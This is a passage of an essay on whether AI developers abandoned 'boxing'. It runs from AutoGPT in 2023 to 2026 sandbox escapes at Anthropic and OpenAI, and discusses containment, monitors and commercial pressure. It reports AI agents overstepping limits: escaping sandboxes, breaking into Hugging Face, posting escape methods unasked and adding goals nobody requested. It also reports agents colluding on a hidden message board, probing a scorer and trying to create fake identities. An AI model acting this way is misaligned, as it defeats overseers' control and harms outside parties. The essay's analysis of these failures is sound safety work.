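Readers on LessWrong reacted with both sarcasm and interest. *Auto-GPT open sourced disaster* quoted an early description of AutoGPT as a program that "autonomously develops and manages businesses to increase net worth". Somebody soon used AutoGPT to make ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to destroy humanity. One commenter thought this might be useful, because the model was too weak to succeed and the attempt could alarm the public. Another pointed out that such an agent needs OpenAI's API for every step, so the company could stop it by banning it. Such a ban is a real form of capability control, but it works only if OpenAI notices the agent in time, and nobody could impose one on an agent that ran on a downloaded model.

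On 2 June, Dan Neidle, a British tax lawyer, described a more ordinary run (Neidle, 2023). He had asked AutoGPT to list advisers who were selling tax-avoidance schemes involving school fees, along with their schemes. It did so, and then decided "entirely on its own" to inform HMRC, the British tax authority. It tried to do this through Twitter, but spent about half an hour failing to work out the API. Neidle blamed this largely on Twitter having closed the API after September 2021, when the model's information ended.

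This is one person's anecdote, and Neidle could give only an approximate version of his prompt. As he remembered it, he began it by saying that he was investigating these advisers. Reporting wrongdoers is a natural next step in an investigation, so the agent's idea had some basis in the prompt. Still, he had asked for a list, and the agent added a goal that would have affected other people. The agent failed because it was not very competent and met an obstacle it didn't understand. Yang, Yue and He (2023) also noted the "limited capability for real-world engagement" of such agents in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, published the same month. They tested theirs on simulated tasks, such as buying things from a mock online shop.

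### Then and now

The joke had appeared by 24 March, the day after the plugins were announced, when the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, who posts as davidad (2023), wrote a mock dialogue on Twitter. In the first half, OpenAI says "It's important for safety that AI-generated code doesn't have direct real-world effects" and that it has therefore disabled internet access for the code interpreter. In the second half, which begins "also OpenAI: we've partnered with Zapier", the company boasts of "over 50,000 actions across 5,000 apps".

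OpenAI's partial answer was that the interpreter would run any program the model wrote, whereas a plugin offers only the operations its maker has defined. This distinction is sensible for a plugin that books restaurant tables, but limiting the model to defined operations offers much less protection when there are 50,000 of them. Someone replying to davidad estimated a 40 per cent chance that people would find a way to run code through Zapier within a couple of weeks. Another raised Mowshowitz's objection, asking what plugins allowed that the API had not.

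Mowshowitz made the link to boxing explicit by heading part of his commentary on the plugins "GPT-4 Right Out of the Box". He began that part by noting that GPT-4 had until then been unable to affect anything outside its chat window. A commenter on his post turned the joke against the safety researchers. In this version, Yudkowsky persuades the optimists that boxing won't work, so they don't try it, and the safety researchers are astonished.

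Yudkowsky's own version reached a wider audience through Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Lex Fridman released a long interview with him, *Max Tegmark* (Fridman, 2023), on 13 April, according to its listing. In a clip from it, *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, the two discussed things that safety researchers had long warned against doing with an AI. Tegmark mentioned teaching it to write code, connecting it to the internet and teaching it about human psychology, and said "oops" about each.

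He then described a recent tweet by Yudkowsky that had given him "one of the best laughs in a while". According to Tegmark, people used to call Yudkowsky stupid for worrying, because developers with a really strong AI would obviously "never connect it to the internet" and would keep it in a box and study it. The tweet contrasted this with the present in a "then" and "now" meme, whose second half was "LOL let's make a chatbot".

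The original tweet has not been found, so Tegmark's retelling is the only evidence of what it said. He was speaking from memory, so the wording may be his own. In his version, the punchline is about releasing a chatbot, and his complaint about internet access comes just before it. *The Case for Halting AI Development*, an Effective Altruism Forum summary of the interview, gave Bing and AutoGPT as the examples of such access.

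Yudkowsky and Soares later made the same contrast in earnest in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on their book's website. They recall sceptics saying fifteen years earlier that nobody would be dumb enough to give an AI much freedom of action, and now find the idea that laboratories might box an advanced AI "rather quaint". They attribute the earlier claim to people they argued with, so it is unclear whether any developer ever made it. They also write that AIs don't get internet access during training. WebGPT, however, had it in 2021.

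### Did developers connect their models from the start?

ChatGPT had an offline stage, although the joke suggests that developers skipped it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and began giving people plugins on 23 March 2023, 113 days later. GPT-3 dates from 2020, more than a year before the WebGPT experiment.

GPT-4 is a better example for the joke. Within ChatGPT it had no web access for at least nine days, and perhaps longer, because someone replying to davidad said that the first plugins worked only with GPT-3.5, an older model. But the first version of GPT-4 that the general public could try was Microsoft's, which had web access from 7 February, five weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4 under its own name. Microsoft may have connected a chatbot even earlier. Gwern mentioned reports that it had tested a prototype of Sydney with users in India in late November 2022, just before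 ChatGPT came out, and that the prototype could already search.

Even without web access, ChatGPT was also far from boxed. By early February 2023, when it was still offline, it had more than 100 million users, who could do whatever they liked with its answers. As someone told davidad, the model "inherently has real world effects through humans".

OpenAI let its models read websites before it let them take actions there. In March 2023, Mowshowitz wondered how long the company would limit its browser to fetching pages. On 23 January 2025, 22 months after announcing plugins, the company launched Operator, an agent that used a web browser to fill in forms and place orders.

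## Is it fair to say that developers abandoned the box?

The 2023 joke is also an argument that developers deserve little trust when they promise to be careful later. Worried people were told that developers would keep a dangerous AI in a box, but developers connected their models to the web instead. The argument holds only if the people who gave that assurance went on to build the models, and if the models they connected were dangerous.

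### Who gave the assurance

The sceptics in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* were predicting what other people would do, around 2010, before OpenAI existed. Nobody seems to have shown that any of the companies that later connected their models had promised to box a powerful AI. The sceptics' mistake is a good reason to doubt outsiders who say that nobody would be foolish enough to do something dangerous with AI, but it is poor evidence that developers break their word.

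Even so, the joke is partly fair. The sceptics thought boxing was so obvious a precaution that developers would do it unprompted, but developers didn't. Anyone who now expects developers to take some other precaution because it seems obvious should probably ask for a published commitment or a law.

### Whether anyone asked for a box

The commenter who turned the joke against safety researchers, in a reply to Mowshowitz's *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box* (2023), also made the serious objection that nobody had pressed companies to box their models. The commenter accepted that Yudkowsky had been right about boxing, but found it strange "to complain about something not happening" when no one had said that it needed to happen. The commenter suggested that a strong campaign might have delayed the new Bing and the plugins by a year or two, but admitted that we can't know.

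Another commenter remembered proposing a box a year earlier and getting nowhere. The plan was to train an AI on data that left out humans and computers, test it in a sandbox, and sell harmless products such as games and artwork. Alignment researchers could study it there and wipe its memory as often as they liked. The safety people he talked to answered that this might buy a little time but would fail against an extremely superhuman AI. A few months later, as he tells it, they thought it sounded reasonable compared with what companies were actually doing. (Someone else asked whether an AI could work out that humans existed from whatever was left in the data, much as Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had warned about simulated worlds.)

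The objection is right that a box that can't hold a superintelligence might still hold something weaker, or slow an escape enough for people to notice it, and that advocates who dismissed boxing outright gave developers no reason to try it. But "no one" is too strong. The 2012 oracle paper recommended physical isolation for every oracle, and the WebGPT paper argued that the burden of proof for web access should rise with a model's abilities. No one campaigned for these recommendations, though, so it is hard to accuse developers of betraying a demand that hardly anyone made.

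It doesn't follow that the safety advocates caused the outcome. When OpenAI announced plugins, it never suggested that boxing was futile, and it gave different reasons for connecting its models. One commenter who called the neglect of boxing the alignment community's largest failure also conceded that OpenAI and its rivals would probably have resisted, because they wanted as much capability as they could get. That seems likely, although public pressure might have won a smaller concession, such as a longer period of offline testing.

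One company's decision to box its models would not bind the others. Suppose ten developers can each build a dangerous model, and each has a 90 per cent chance of keeping it boxed. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten do so is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. In practice the odds may be worse, because each developer that unboxes its model puts pressure on the rest to do the same. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if one company constrained its AI tightly, control of the future would go to an AI from "a more reckless actor".

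AI companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, according to Marks, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models (Fortune, 2026). Competitors can step in quickly. After Anthropic held out against the US Defense Department on safety grounds in a dispute over military use, the department cut its use of Claude, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

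Other precautions face this difficulty too. Another commenter on Mowshowitz's post pointed out that a friendly AI doesn't remove the danger either, unless something stops other people from building unfriendly ones. Any burdensome precaution needs general agreement or enforcement.

### Why developers connected their models

OpenAI said in March 2023 that users had been asking for plugins since ChatGPT launched. Plugins let a model look up facts that aren't in its training data, including recent ones, and give references that users can check. The company also cited its own working paper, which found that models with tools would probably have much greater economic effects than models without them.

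Gwern makes a more general case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A "tool AI" only computes, while people approve and carry out every action. Gwern argues that such systems will be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than agents, because agents can act for themselves and learn how to learn. AutoGPT's default mode shows the loss of efficiency, because the program could go no faster than the person typing "y". If Gwern is also right about intelligence, developers who box their systems give up some of the ability they are competing to build.

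Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether developers will box an AI and answer, more bluntly, "They won't." They write that an AI makes more money if it can read email and search the web, and that Microsoft and Apple were already promoting assistants that could see a user's messages, photos and calendar. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, another page on their book's website, adds that companies try to make AIs act more independently because users want it.

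None of these reasons shows that connecting the models was safe. The safety argument in 2023 was that the models were too weak to do much harm, and that people would learn from their failures. One commenter on Mowshowitz's post would "rather they break now while stakes are low". OpenAI similarly said it was releasing plugins gradually to study their real-world use and the safety problems they raised.

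Others doubted that people would learn the right lesson. One commenter asked how long the stakes would stay low. Another predicted that a series of privacy breaches and petty crimes would teach the public to underestimate the risk, because people get used to such things. That commenter added that OpenAI already knew as much as the public was likely to find out, and had gone ahead anyway. A third compared language models to a sword coated in lead. A child might learn caution from an ordinary sword, but lead poisoning damages the ability to learn, and the commenter expected more advanced language models to damage public understanding in a similar way.

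The relaxed view was about right for the models of 2023. Neidle's agent, for example, couldn't work out how to contact the tax authority through Twitter. The old assurance was about a dangerous AI, so connecting GPT-4 didn't really contradict it. But developers kept adding connections as their models improved. The case for early exposure depends on somebody acting on the early warnings, and events in 2026 tested whether anybody would.

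### The sandbox in 2026

Developers never gave up boxes entirely, because they still run models in sandboxes during training and testing. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's sandboxes restrict what code a model can run and whether it can affect anything outside them. For some tasks, the sandboxes have no internet access.

A sandbox is a narrower box than the one people argued about in 2000, which enclosed the machine running the AI. It usually encloses only the computer on which the AI acts, while the model runs elsewhere. It is also temporary, and developers may give the same model web access as soon as the test is over.

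In 2026 Anthropic reported a test in which a simulated user told an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to try to escape from a secured sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model gained broad internet access from a system that was supposed to reach only a few chosen services. The researcher found out from an unexpected email. The model then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites, which it had not been asked to do.

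The model had been told to escape, so its success is evidence of ability rather than a wish to be free. The posts it made without being asked are more worrying. Anthropic added that this was not a full escape, because the model never showed that it could reach the company's internal systems or its own weights, the numbers that make up the model.

The model also sometimes got around network restrictions during training without being asked. It tried in about 0.05 per cent of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01 per cent. In every case Anthropic saw, it used the access only as a shortcut to finish its task.

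Anthropic had also tried something close to the original proposal, on a small scale. Before letting staff use the model as an agent, it held the model back for 24 hours while a team looked for signs that the model might act against Anthropic. The team found no evidence of coherent hostile goals and recommended going ahead. The most concerning behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use inside the company.

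The company blamed the short testing window, the small group of testers and the difficulty of imitating very long working sessions. The problem was also rare, which made it easy to miss, just as random checks of an oracle's answers can miss rare errors. Holding an AI until it seems safe works only as well as the tests people run in the meantime, even when the AI isn't trying to fool them.

A much more serious failure came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these were impossible. Agents stuck on them found flaws in an internal service that OpenAI let them use to install software. They used the service to exchange messages and reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company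 that hosts AI models and datasets.

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they counted roughly 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

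OpenAI (2026) initially described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents had already found a way to generate the answers, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained those answers properly. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

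OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and promised more isolated sandboxes and tighter limits on internet access. It had received earlier warnings, as agents had started leaving each other messages in May, and late that month an internal team saw some of this activity and some forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand its significance. Staff rebuilt the affected service, which happened to wipe the message board, but they then restarted the tests, and the agents had a new board by 8 July.

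OpenAI also didn't run its automated monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, on these tests. It later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The sandboxed models also had less protection than the ones in OpenAI's public products, because the company left out safeguards it uses there in order to measure the models' full hacking ability. In a later experiment, ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software cut the tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

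### No gatekeeper to persuade

These escapes were very different from the 2002 games, in which the player acting as the AI wanted to get out and had to persuade a person to agree. The agents of July 2026 were trying to pass a test, and they reached the internet without asking anybody, through ordinary security flaws that Yudkowsky had deliberately left out of his game. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, wrote that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". Because they didn't need anyone's agreement, we can learn little from these escapes about whether a person could have resisted them.

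One agent suggested sending a polite email to the owner of a dataset to ask for access. Another rejected this as social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people to get past security. But the agents did persuade each other. One stopped because it recognised that attacking a real company was outside its task. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first took this as authorisation and carried on. Some agents refused to take part at all.

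In other tests, models came closer to manipulating people. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The actions included attempts to create fake online identities, which are useful mainly for deceiving people.

OpenAI kept its word about slowing down, though only after its models had broken into another company. Its response is some evidence against dismissing every assurance a developer gives. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. It also slowed the release of a new model, Astra, over possible critical cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman,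 wrote that "we always said we would take action" if abilities outran safety. However, The Stack, a technology news site, cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to such an incident.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

By November 2026, some people at the leading companies did not want their strongest models released to the public at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, which had been difficult or impossible to contain in some tests. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted to stop training new models. One researcher warned that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

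One proposal was to reserve future models for internal use and sell products based on their work in areas such as science and mathematics. This arrangement resembles the jail in Carl Feynman's story, whose visitors left with valuable advice while the AI stayed inside. The proposal would keep criminals from using the models directly, but customers would still act on the results, and employees would still put the models to work on the company's own computers.

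An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. An OpenAI spokesperson said OpenAI had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

Anthropic's reply fits what happened that year. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did the most to drive the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic had seen a few dozen significant incidents while its staff used Mythos Preview, nearly all with earlier versions. In August it disclosed "Model 2", which it had no plans to release but already used "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Such a model has no public users, but it can act on the systems its developer uses to build and guard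 the next model.
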